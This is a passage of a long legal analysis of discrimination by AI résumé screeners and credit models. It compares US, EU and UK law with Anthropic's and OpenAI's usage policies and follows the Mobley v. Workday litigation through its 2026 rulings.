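| Jobs: age 40 and over | Yes for employees; courts disagree about applicants | Low priority under the 2025 order |
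| Jobs: disability | Yes, under the text of the Americans with Disabilities Act | Low priority under the 2025 order |
| Housing | Yes, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015 | Low priority under the 2025 order |
| Credit | Disputed | CFPB and FTC deny that the claim exists |
| Federally funded programmes, under Title VI | No, since 2001 | Five departments have repealed their effects rules |

Workers can still sue over unintentional discrimination, but doing so is harder without an agency's help. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close their pending disparate-impact charges, which left those workers to go to court alone. A claimant needs applicant data from the employer, an expert to analyse it, and a lawyer willing to wait years to be paid. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so someone who wins a disparate-impact case can get back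 pay and a court order that ends the practice, but not those damages. That will rarely justify the cost for one rejected applicant, so these cases mostly make sense as class actions.

The Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion because the Constitution treats classification by age much less strictly than classification by race. But two federal appeals courts have held that only employees, not outside applicants, can sue over unintended effects under the age statute, and a résumé screener affects hardly anyone except applicants. A federal court in California took the opposite view in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a vendor of hiring software.

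Credit is the least certain field. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, noted in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit act. Her successors reply that the act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against" an applicant and does not mention effects. They also rely, as Consumer Finance Monitor explains, on the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, under which judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That decision weakens the old Regulation B but gives the new one no special authority, so the Massachusetts court will have to interpret the act itself. The plaintiffs have the earlier rulings on their side, but the Supreme Court's recent preference for literal readings favours the government.

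### Should unintended effects count at all?

The best evidence for the administration's view is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit from the minority candidates. Firefighters who had passed then sued the city for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the disparate-impact rule puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers examine the racial results of their policies and act on them.

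The Office of Legal Counsel therefore argues that the Constitution, which bars the government from discriminating by race, also bars it from pushing employers to do so. If employers can safely avoid liability only by hiring in proportion to each group, the office argues, liability for effects works like a quota that no legislature would enact. The office accepts that courts may treat unequal results as evidence of hidden intent. It takes the same approach as *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a central part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

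The FTC adds that the doctrine has no natural limit, since almost any requirement affects some group more than others. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification that had made a difference in a real case without a disparate impact on some group, and who has not had to pay. The FTC also objects to the way agencies have proved their cases. When lenders hold no data on race, investigators have estimated it from surnames and addresses, with high error rates for minorities. A company found liable also bears the stigma of racism even if nobody there had a racist motive.

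The pressure is real, and in *Ricci* an employer gave way to it, but the employer was held liable under existing law for doing so. An employer facing a gap in test results can lawfully respond without a quota by showing that the test measures ability to do the job, or by replacing it with one that does. Former Democratic EEOC officials, quoted by Olson and Savage, call the claim that companies routinely use workforce data to set quotas "unsupported speculation". They were defending their own record, but the administration's case relies more on incentives and a few disputes than on any measure of how often employers use quotas.

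The case for keeping the doctrine starts with requirements that serve no useful purpose, like Duke Power's diploma requirement. US law has no general rule that a hiring test must be useful. An employer can choose staff by star sign, as long as star signs don't correlate with a protected characteristic. The duty to justify unequal effects is often the only reason anyone has to check whether a screening test measures ability to do the job. Whether it does is a serious question when a language model scores applicants without explanation.

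The FTC's main reply is that disparate-treatment claims are enough, because judges have long experience of recognising false excuses. That experience helps when a manager hides a motive, but not when a hospital buys a screener in good faith and the software penalises career gaps, because the hospital has no motive to hide. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, the hospital would become liable mainly if it learned of the disparity and refused to use an available, equally good alternative. Such an alternative may be easier to prove with software than with a paper exam, because a vendor can change an instruction, rerun the same 600 résumés and compare the results within a day. The claimant still needs access to the product to show this.

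The Office of Legal Counsel writes that even race-neutral steps count as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, if a vendor found that Black applicants passed at half the rate of white applicants and retrained its model to narrow the gap, the white applicants who lost places could bring a claim against it. The Supreme Court was more permissive in *Ricci*, where it accepted that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before giving it. A vendor that adjusts its model before release therefore has a stronger legal position than an employer that discards a shortlist because it dislikes the result. But no court has settled how far that distinction applies to a model that its vendor updates every few weeks.

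### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies look for these effects in advance. Its Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on discrimination by AI. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a protected characteristic. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. Deployers also had to assess their systems regularly, tell people when they used them, and offer an appeal against unfavourable decisions. The act exempted testing for bias and the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

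The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In April, xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, sued to stop the act. It mainly argued that the act violated its free speech, because a model's design and answers are expression and the state would force xAI to alter them to fit Colorado's idea of fairness. It also argued that the act was too vague to follow and would regulate business done in other states.

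The Justice Department then intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated equal protection because it pushed companies to discriminate in order to avoid unequal results, and because its diversity exemption openly allowed discrimination in one direction. This is the constitutional objection to Title VII, applied to a state law.

The free-speech claim is plausible for a chatbot's essay on immigration but much weaker for a score that a hospital uses to reject an applicant for a clerk's job, because the law has long regulated hiring decisions even though employers announce them in words. The government's objection to the exemption is more specific, since the act did treat some efforts to change a group's make-up more leniently than others. But striking out the exemption would have answered that objection and left the duty of care in place.

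The dispute ended without a ruling on these points. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and in May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, neither law is in force. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the required assessments. Instead, it gives people notice when automated technology helps to decide about them, an explanation of unfavourable outcomes, and a way to correct their data and ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it. From January a rejected applicant in Colorado should learn more about the decision, but a claim that it was discriminatory will have to rest on ordinary civil-rights law.

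### Other states and the federal challenge to them

Several states have applied their existing discrimination law to AI. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting people to discrimination in hiring, promotion or dismissal. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. The provision itself mentions no business justification, so courts will have to decide whether an employer can defend a screening tool that has an unequal effect but accurately measures applicants' ability to do the job.

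California's Civil Rights Council added automated decision systems to its employment regulations in October 2025. The rules cover unintended effects and make evidence of bias testing relevant to a claim or defence, including how recent and thorough the testing was and how the employer responded to the results. A claimant can therefore cite a Californian employer's failure to test its screening tool. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted general disparate-impact rules in December 2025, with a three-step test similar to the federal one. These rules apply to housing and lending as well as employment, and explicitly address automated tools.

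Connecticut's privacy law requires companies that profile consumers to assess any foreseeable risk of "unlawful disparate impact". That law does not count job applicants as consumers, but a 2026 act provides that the use of an automated tool is no defence to an employment discrimination complaint. New York has also written disparate impact into state law, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

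Texas took the opposite approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, which prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. If the hospital's screener rejected twice as many women as men, applicants in Chicago could bring a claim under a state law written for AI, but applicants in Houston would have to rely on Title VII or Texas's older employment law.

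The federal government wants to limit the states that went further. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's act by name, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects. He also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

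The FTC appears to have responded with its proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026 on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The media advocacy group Free Press describes the proposal in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* as pressure on AI companies not to remedy algorithmic bias. In its formal comments, Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI cases dealt with companies' deceptive claims about their products. Treating a correction for bias as deception would go considerably further than those cases.

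The idea of accuracy also fits hiring badly. A model can be right or wrong about the year someone graduated, but a score of 73 out of 100 for a billing clerk is a prediction, accurate only by some chosen measure of a good clerk. If the measure is whom the hospital hired in the past, a perfectly accurate model will reproduce past discrimination. The proposal's legal force is also doubtful, because a policy statement does not have the force of a statute or binding regulation. A court would need some other basis to find a state law invalid.

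### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Under EU and UK law, an employer that acted in good faith must still justify a rule that disadvantages a protected group. Neither body of law has ever treated unequal effects mainly as evidence of hidden motives. Two court decisions that predate language models apply unusually well to opaque software.

At the Danish company Danfoss, women earned less than men on average, and the pay system was so opaque that nobody could tell which criterion produced the difference. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that the employer therefore had to prove that its system did not discriminate. Otherwise the women could never have won, because they could not identify the step that harmed them. The US Office of Legal Counsel would require the claimant to identify that step.

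The UK Supreme Court went further in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a skills test before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates over 35 at about 37% of the rate of younger ones, but nobody knew why. The court held that claimants must show that a test disadvantages their group and that they suffered the same disadvantage, but do not have to explain why the test has that effect. The employer can still win by justifying the test. The same reasoning would apply, with little change, to a model whose scores nobody can explain.

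Intent still affects the remedy in Britain. When an employer has discriminated indirectly without meaning to, an employment tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation. Public bodies in Great Britain also have a duty to think about equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court accepted that the manufacturer had understandable commercial reasons for keeping details of its training data secret, but ruled that this secrecy did not excuse the police.

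The weakness of European law is practical, because claimants still need enough facts to raise a presumption of discrimination, and an applicant with only a rejection email has very few.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone complains of discrimination. It classifies them as high-risk if they are used for recruitment, credit scoring, access to education, eligibility for public benefits, or pricing life and health insurance. Most duties fall on the system's "provider", which in the hospital example is the vendor of the screener, not the company that supplied the underlying model.

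The vendor must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Where appropriate, the instructions it gives the hospital must state how well the system performs for specific groups. The Act uses the test for discrimination in the equality directives rather than its own, so it also covers indirect discrimination.

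The data rules may require less of a vendor that builds on another company's language model. If a system is developed without training a model, the rules cover only the data used to test it. A vendor that wrote instructions for another company's model could argue that it trained nothing. It would then not have to examine the text the provider used to train the model, which is the largest body of text behind the scores.

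None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other uses listed above. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Until then the equality directives apply in full, but without the duties that would generate much of the evidence.

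The same amendments changed a rule that affects bias testing. A company cannot compare results by ethnicity unless it knows or estimates people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that restricted list, so those comparisons are easier. The original AI Act let vendors of high-risk systems use the restricted data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. Vendors had to limit access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

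The 2026 version extends this permission to other AI systems and models, and to deployers as well as vendors, but still requires strict necessity. The permission is in the Act's general provisions, so it does not appear to depend on the postponed dates. A hospital in Lyon could therefore use applicants' ethnicity to check its screener if no less intrusive method worked. A vendor in Ohio that corrected its model after the same check would have to consider whether the US Justice Department would call the correction discrimination.

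## Where do provider rules and the law differ?

Anti-discrimination law applies to a hospital whether or not the hospital agrees to it, while a provider's usage policy binds only companies that have accepted it by contract. A rejected applicant is not a party to that contract, so the applicant can normally rely on the law but not on the policy.

### How a usage policy becomes binding

A vendor that builds a résumé screener on Claude agrees to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The usage policy is "incorporated by reference" into these terms, a standard drafting device that makes it part of the contract. The vendor therefore has a contractual duty to Anthropic to follow the whole policy, even if nobody at the company has read it. OpenAI used the same device in its services agreement of May 2025.

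The hospital has no contract with either provider, so both providers hold the vendor responsible for what its users do. A careful vendor will therefore copy the providers' restrictions into its own contract with the hospital. If the recruiter then tells the screener to reject women, the hospital breaks its contract with the vendor, and the vendor breaks its contract with the provider.

Scholars describe the legal force of these policies differently. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compares the policies of 30 developers and calls them "legally binding". *Private Ordering, Generative AI and the 'Platformisation Paradigm'* (2025) studies private ordering (rules that companies set by contract rather than legislatures by statute). It classes acceptable-use policies, along with statements of principle and codes of conduct, as "less enforceable" than terms and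 conditions. For business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI, much of that contrast disappears because the policy is part of the terms. But the policies' wording is still vague and may stay so, because both companies send most disputes to arbitration and courts will therefore publish few rulings on what a phrase such as "meaningfully review" requires.

Anthropic's general terms also help to interpret its discrimination clause. They confirm that "including" does not limit a list. Section titles do not affect the clause's meaning, so a customer could not easily argue that it covers only hateful conduct because it appears under a heading about hateful behaviour. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would have helped a recruiter who claimed that the clause leaves out age, but Anthropic's terms waive that rule by treating neither side as the drafter.

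Under the May 2025 text of OpenAI's agreement, a customer is generally bound by the usage policy in force when it last signed or renewed, and later updates don't apply to order forms that both sides have already signed. A vendor that signed a two-year order in September 2025 could therefore still be under the older policy, which named discrimination, while a competitor that signed a year later would not be.

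### Traits, intent and exceptions

Each of the main statutes has a closed list of characteristics, so a claimant whose trait is not listed has to fit it under one that is. Anthropic's list is open, but only to "protected attributes", and the company does not explain whose protection counts. The most likely reading is that the eight named attributes count everywhere and others count where the law protects them. Age would then qualify in the United States, the EU and the UK.

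Anthropic's policy names caste as a protected characteristic, but none of the main US, EU or UK statutes does. A British appeal tribunal accepted in 2014 that caste could sometimes fall under ethnic origin. If a recruiter in Houston or Manchester told an AI screener to favour one caste, the instruction would clearly break Anthropic's policy, but a lawyer would have to argue about whether it was race discrimination.

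A provider's ban on illegal use follows local law, so it narrows whenever the law does, while a separate discrimination clause does not. Anthropic forbids customers to violate the laws "in your jurisdiction", and OpenAI's agreement forbids use that violates "applicable laws". OpenAI's agreement covers civil wrongs such as employment discrimination more clearly than its usage policy, which bans "illicit activities". If the courts uphold the new federal reading of the credit act, a US lender whose model produces an unjustified racial gap will no longer be breaking that act. The ban on illegal use will then require less of the lender, but Anthropic's discrimination clause will stay the same.

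Anthropic's clause would protect borrowers more if it clearly covered unintended effects. It forbids discriminatory practices "on the basis of" protected attributes, which most readers would take to mean that the attribute was a reason for the decision. The phrase alone doesn't settle whether intent is required, because Title VII, as printed in govinfo's *Title 42*, uses it both for an employer who deliberately hires by sex and in the provision on disparate impact. But that provision includes the words "disparate impact", and Anthropic's clause has nothing similar. An arbitrator would probably want some sign that the attribute itself influenced the decision.

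Unlike Anthropic's clause, the law also has exceptions. Title VII lets an employer hire by religion, sex or national origin where this is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that it is reasonably necessary for the business to operate normally. The exception does not cover race or color. Perkins (2025) describes it as a complete defence to a finding of discrimination and notes that courts have kept it narrow because a broad exception would nullify the ban. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* has a similar exception for occupational requirements, which can cover race. The employer must show that the nature or context of the work calls for the requirement and that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

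Sometimes the law even requires different treatment, as when a deaf applicant needs a written interview. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to forbid this. The word "discriminatory" can be read to mean only unjustified distinctions, which would allow the legal exceptions, but customers have to make that interpretation themselves.

Providers can also make exceptions to their own rules. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may exempt chosen partners from particular rules. A benefits agency could negotiate such terms without claimants knowing, but it could not negotiate an exemption from a discrimination statute.

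### Who can complain, and what happens then

If one of the hospital's rejected applicants suspects that the screener scored her lower because she is a woman, she can bring a claim against the hospital under Title VII or the Equality Act. Suing over the usage policy is much harder because she isn't a party to any of the contracts. She may not know which policy applies, since neither provider requires the hospital to name the model it used.

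Contract law sometimes lets an outsider sue if the parties made the contract for that person's benefit. OpenAI rules this out with a clause stating that its agreement has "no intended third-party beneficiaries". Anthropic's commercial terms have no such clause, and its usage policy describes the high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals". An applicant's lawyer could try to use that wording to argue that the contract was made for the applicant's benefit.

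An outsider's attempt to enforce the contract would probably fail. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with US customers, lets an outsider sue only if helping the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected a worker's claim under her employer's contract with a payroll company, because the employer had hired the company for its own benefit. A contract to screen résumés looks much the same. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British and EU customers, and it usually allows only the parties to sue.

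The applicant can report the problem to Anthropic, which invites people to notify it of biased outputs and may then warn the customer or slow, suspend or terminate its access. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the customer has broken the policy, whereas a claimant may need years of litigation. Another advantage over a claimant is that the customer must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how it uses the model.

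However, suspending the vendor doesn't reopen the 560 rejections, and the vendor may have the screener running on another company's model within days. Suspension also cuts off every employer that uses the product. OpenAI's agreement includes a narrower step, asking the vendor to suspend only the offending user.

A court can order the hospital to change its practice and to compensate the applicant. Title VII damages for intentional discrimination can reach $300,000 per claimant, depending on the employer's size. British tribunals have no upper limit on compensation. If a provider sued a vendor for breaking the usage policy, any money would go to the provider.

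### Five instructions to a résumé ranker

The differences are easier to see when one product receives several instructions. The product here is a ranker built on a commercial model, which reads each résumé and returns a score. Four of the instructions below come from an ordinary employer such as the hospital, and the one about a refuge comes from the charity that runs it. The results listed are the likely ones, assuming that a person properly reviews the ranking, as both providers require.

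| Instruction | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy | US law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject women | Breach | Breach, because the use is illegal | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Prefer "digital natives" | Probably a breach, though the clause does not name age | Follows the law | Uncertain; possible claim from age 40 | Probably unlawful; the employer may try to justify it |
| Hire only women for a women's refuge | Probably allowed, though the text has no exception | Probably allowed; guessing sex from names may be a breach | Lawful for some posts, uncertain for others | Lawful for posts that need it |
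| Add points for under-represented groups | Probably a breach | Probably a breach where illegal or where the model guesses the group | Unlawful for race and sex; allowed for disability | Unlawful for race and sex; allowed for disability |
| Penalise career gaps, including those caused by illness | Uncertain; largely follows the law | Follows the law | Uncertain; strongest claim is under disability law | Often unlawful if the illness is a disability, unless justified |

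All four systems prohibit the employer's instruction to reject women. Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, and UK law has no general justification for direct sex discrimination. A recruiter's approval of the resulting all-male shortlist does not make the discrimination lawful.

"Digital natives" usually means people who grew up with the internet, but the ranker has to turn the phrase into a score. One model might score applicants on software experience and another on graduation year, so the same phrase could produce a skills test in one product and an age limit in another. The employer may not know which of these its product applies.

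In the United States, the employer would argue that it wanted computer skills. Two Supreme Court rulings support this defense. In 1993 the Court held that acting on something merely correlated with age is not age discrimination, and in 2009 it required claimants to prove that age was the decisive reason. An employer whose ranker demonstrably scored graduation years would still be legally vulnerable.

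British applicants have an easier case because the Equality Act requires employers to justify treating anyone worse because of age. An employer that wants people who can use a spreadsheet can test that skill, which makes a preference for a particular generation hard to defend.

#### The women's refuge

A flat ban fits the refuge worst. *Equality at work*, a guide from the British trade union Prospect that draws on the equality regulator, gives a women-only refuge as an example of an employer that could restrict its staff by sex. The exception depends on the work, so the case for restricting a post is much stronger for a counsellor who meets residents at night than for a bookkeeper in an office across town. The same distinction would matter in the United States, where each post the charity restricted would have to fall within the narrow occupational exception.

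Most résumés do not state the applicant's sex, so the charity's ranker would have to infer it from the name. OpenAI forbids "inferring sensitive attributes", a phrase it doesn't define but that plausibly covers sex. The charity might then comply with the law but break the provider's rule. It could avoid this by asking applicants their sex on an application form.

Guessing is risky under UK law too. For most occupational requirements, an employer is protected if it had reasonable grounds to think the applicant did not meet the requirement. Parliament removed that protection for requirements to be of a particular sex. If the ranker mistakes a woman called Robin for a man and rejects her, the refuge cannot rely on its honest mistake. Discriminating against someone because they are wrongly thought to be male is still discrimination. The ranker also cannot determine biological sex from a name,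 which matters for transgender applicants because, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Separate sex toilets* (2026), the UK Supreme Court has ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, whatever a person's Gender Recognition Certificate states.

#### Extra points

The law treats adding points for an under-represented race or sex much like any other use of those traits, even though the aim is fairness. An employer might argue that Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by group doesn't apply to a résumé score because it is not a test, but the rule against disparate treatment would probably prohibit the extra points anyway. Under one unusual exception, businesses on or near an Indian reservation may openly prefer Native Americans who live there.

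British law allows slightly more. The official notes to *Section 159* (2010) of the Equality Act say that an employer may favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if the candidates are "as qualified as each other". The employer must consider each case on its merits and cannot have a policy of automatic preference. Giving every Black applicant five extra points would be an automatic preference, and would rank some of them above better-qualified candidates.

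Ranking software makes ties look easier to identify than they are. Two applicants who both score 81 are equally qualified only if the score captures what the employer wants, including suitability and competence. An employer could reasonably treat applicants with scores of 80 and 81 as tied if a recruiter had compared them, but it could not let the software break every tie the same way.

Both British and US law treat disability differently from race. A British employer may treat disabled applicants more favourably than non-disabled ones, and US federal law gives non-disabled applicants no claim if they are passed over because they are not disabled. Yet Anthropic's clause covers disability in the same words as race. Read literally, it forbids giving disabled applicants extra points, which both legal systems allow. An arbitrator would probably decide that lawful help for disabled people is not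 "discriminatory", but Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

#### Career gaps

The systems differ most over the instruction about career gaps, which few employers would see anything wrong with. Under the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, an employer discriminates if it treats a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from the disability, and the official notes give disability-related absence as the example. The applicant doesn't need statistics about a group or a comparison with anyone else. The employer can defend itself by justifying the penalty, or by showing that it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have known.

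Software complicates that last defence. An applicant may write that she spent 2024 in treatment for breast cancer, which UK law treats as a disability from diagnosis. If the ranker reads that line and deducts eight points, and no human opens the file, it is unclear whether the hospital knows about her disability. But it would be hard for the hospital to argue that it could not reasonably have known what was in a document it had invited her to send. An applicant who leaves a gap in her work history unexplained has a weaker claim. A short-term condition, such as a broken leg that heals in three months, is not normally a disability.

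A rule against employment gaps also disadvantages women, who more often stop work to care for children, so the employer may face a claim of indirect sex discrimination. Since January 2024, people outside the disadvantaged group have been able to bring such claims too. For example, a father who spent four years at home with his children could claim that the rule puts him at substantively the same disadvantage as women.

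In the United States, the applicant with cancer could argue that the ranker screens her out because of a disability, and the employer would have to show that unbroken employment matters for the job. A woman with a childcare gap would need a disparate-impact claim under Title VII. That claim still exists, but federal agencies no longer bring it, and the Justice Department is urging a defence that would be much easier for employers to meet.

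Neither provider mentions career gaps. Anthropic's discrimination clause names disability, but whether it bars a penalty for absence again depends on whether "on the basis of" covers effects. An instruction to penalize gaps is most likely to breach the ban on illegal use, which depends on location. A hospital in Leeds could violate Anthropic's policy with an instruction that is permissible, or at least defensible, for a hospital in Houston.

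### Extra protection or shifted responsibility?

Provider rules add some protection where the law is weak. Anthropic's, for instance, cover caste and require human review and disclosure in places where no statute does. Provider rules may also work without anyone complaining, because companies use them in training. If the model refuses to discriminate, it protects an applicant even if she never learns that someone tried to discriminate against her. Klyman reports that many developers describe human-feedback training as a way to make models less likely to produce what their policies forbid. Meta's report on Llama 2 lists discrimination among the harms this training was meant to reduce.

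Protection is weakest where US law has been scaled back the most, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly forbids unintended discriminatory effects except by referring to the law. A provider could fill that gap by requiring customers to test for unequal results, but so far these two have chosen procedures instead.

Private rules are also uneven. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 developers and warns of fragmentation. A vendor can switch its applicant screener to another model and no longer be bound by an explicit ban on discrimination, while the anti-discrimination statutes stay the same. *PRISM* (2024), a proposal for the safety of open models, found that companies with closed models tended to impose more restrictions than those with open models. It also describes acceptable-use policies in general as "difficult in practice" to enforce.

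The complaint that providers shift responsibility has stronger support in the contracts. Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose and does not promise that outputs are accurate. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs. Both companies also require an indemnity, a promise by the customer to pay if someone else sues the provider. Anthropic's covers claims related to use that violates the usage policy or to the customer's inputs, which in a résumé screener are the résumés. OpenAI's is broader, covering any claim related to an application the customer has built, even if the customer broke no rule. The providers' promises to defend customers mainly concern intellectual property, and neither agreement extends that protection to discrimination claims against a vendor.

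This is fair enough when a customer instructs the model to reject women, because the customer wrote the instruction and could have left it out. It is much less fair when the bias comes from the model's training. Suppose Claude's training leads it to score women slightly lower for technical jobs, the vendor never notices, and a court finds the resulting rejections unlawful. The vendor has then broken an applicable law, and therefore the usage policy, because of a flaw in a model that Anthropic trained and the vendor could not inspect. On paper, the vendor might also owe Anthropic an indemnity for the lawsuit.

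Anthropic's terms soften this by excluding claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law or breaches of the agreement. But a provider that did not make the hiring decision may not have violated any discrimination law, and then the exclusion would not help the vendor. These clauses only determine which of the companies pays, and they cannot take away any right a statute gives an applicant to sue any of those companies.

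## Who is liable when an AI tool discriminates?

A rejected applicant can usually sue the employer most easily. A hospital, for example, has the same duties under US employment law whether it screens applicants itself or buys a product to do it. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) warns that "the employer will be liable for mistakes made by third-party vendors". But suing one hospital changes hiring only at that hospital, while the vendor may be scoring applicants for thousands of other employers.

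*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, is the main test of whether applicants can sue the vendor directly. So far the judge has decided which claims may go ahead and whom the plaintiffs' lawyers could notify, and for those purposes she mostly assumed that the allegations were true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### Mobley's claims against Workday

Workday sells software that large employers use to manage staff and job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. Some rejections, including his, allegedly came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), which draws on Reuters in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The plaintiffs take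 that speed as a sign that no person had looked at the applications. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race without his name.

In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. That created a legal problem, because Workday was not hiring for any of those jobs. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* sets out the three theories his lawyers offered. Workday might be an employment agency, which finds workers for employers; the employers' agent, acting on their behalf; or an indirect employer, with enough control over access to other companies' jobs to count as an employer itself.

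In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint for not supporting any of the three theories, but let him try again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In April the EEOC, then still under Burrows, filed a brief on his side. It argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent, because employers had handed it control over significant parts of their hiring. Workday replied that it performed no function that employers traditionally perform, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

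### The ruling that a vendor can be an agent

On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, accepted the theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent. The three federal statutes on job discrimination define an employer to include its agents. If Mobley's account was right, Workday's customers had delegated the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants to its software. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and the claims that it had discriminated intentionally, so the federal case now rests on disparate impact.

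Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet maker. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off, the spreadsheet only carries out the employer's rule, so its maker is not the employer's agent. Workday's software allegedly did more, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and was therefore "participating in the decision-making process".

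On that reasoning, a vendor's exposure grows with the judgement its product involves. The hospital's résumé screener involves far more judgement than a filter that removes everyone without a nursing licence, which is much like the spreadsheet. A vendor could reduce its legal risk by making its product cruder, though cruder rules can discriminate too.

### The age collective

Four more plaintiffs over 40 joined Mobley, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. Under the age statute, people who sue together form a "collective", which each person must opt in to. On 16 May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) approved notice to potential members. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition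 if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

Workday objected that the collective had no members because Workday's software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature compares the skills in the job posting with those in the résumé and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Lin left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" would also count.

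The company also warned that a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, since it estimated that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin rejected this argument, writing, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." She also held that members did not have to show that they were qualified for the jobs. In a claim seeking an order to stop the practice, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, though qualifications could matter later for damages.

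The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard at the first stage. They needed substantial allegations that one policy affected them all, and Lin refused to weigh Workday's evidence against those allegations. Workday could ask her to break up the collective after both sides exchanged evidence. Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gives the deadline for joining as 7 March 2026. More than 15,000 people joined, a tiny fraction of the number Workday had feared.

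### The rulings of 2026

Workday tried to end the age claim by arguing that the statute protects only employees, not applicants, from unintended discriminatory effects. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, filed a brief against that argument, and Lin sided with the applicants. Some commentators treated her order of 6 March 2026 as a turning point, but the employment lawyer Heather Bussing sums up the result as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

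The June ruling, on claims the plaintiffs had added under California's discrimination law, mattered more. Workday argued that this law does not cover people living outside California who apply for jobs outside it. At the hearing Lin called that position "odd". Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she thought it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries. On 22 June she held that Workday could be liable under California law because it had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its headquarters there. Many software companies have their headquarters in California, so other judges may face the same argument. A state claim would also survive if Title VII were narrowed, but it might not survive a Supreme Court ruling that liability for discriminatory effects is unconstitutional.

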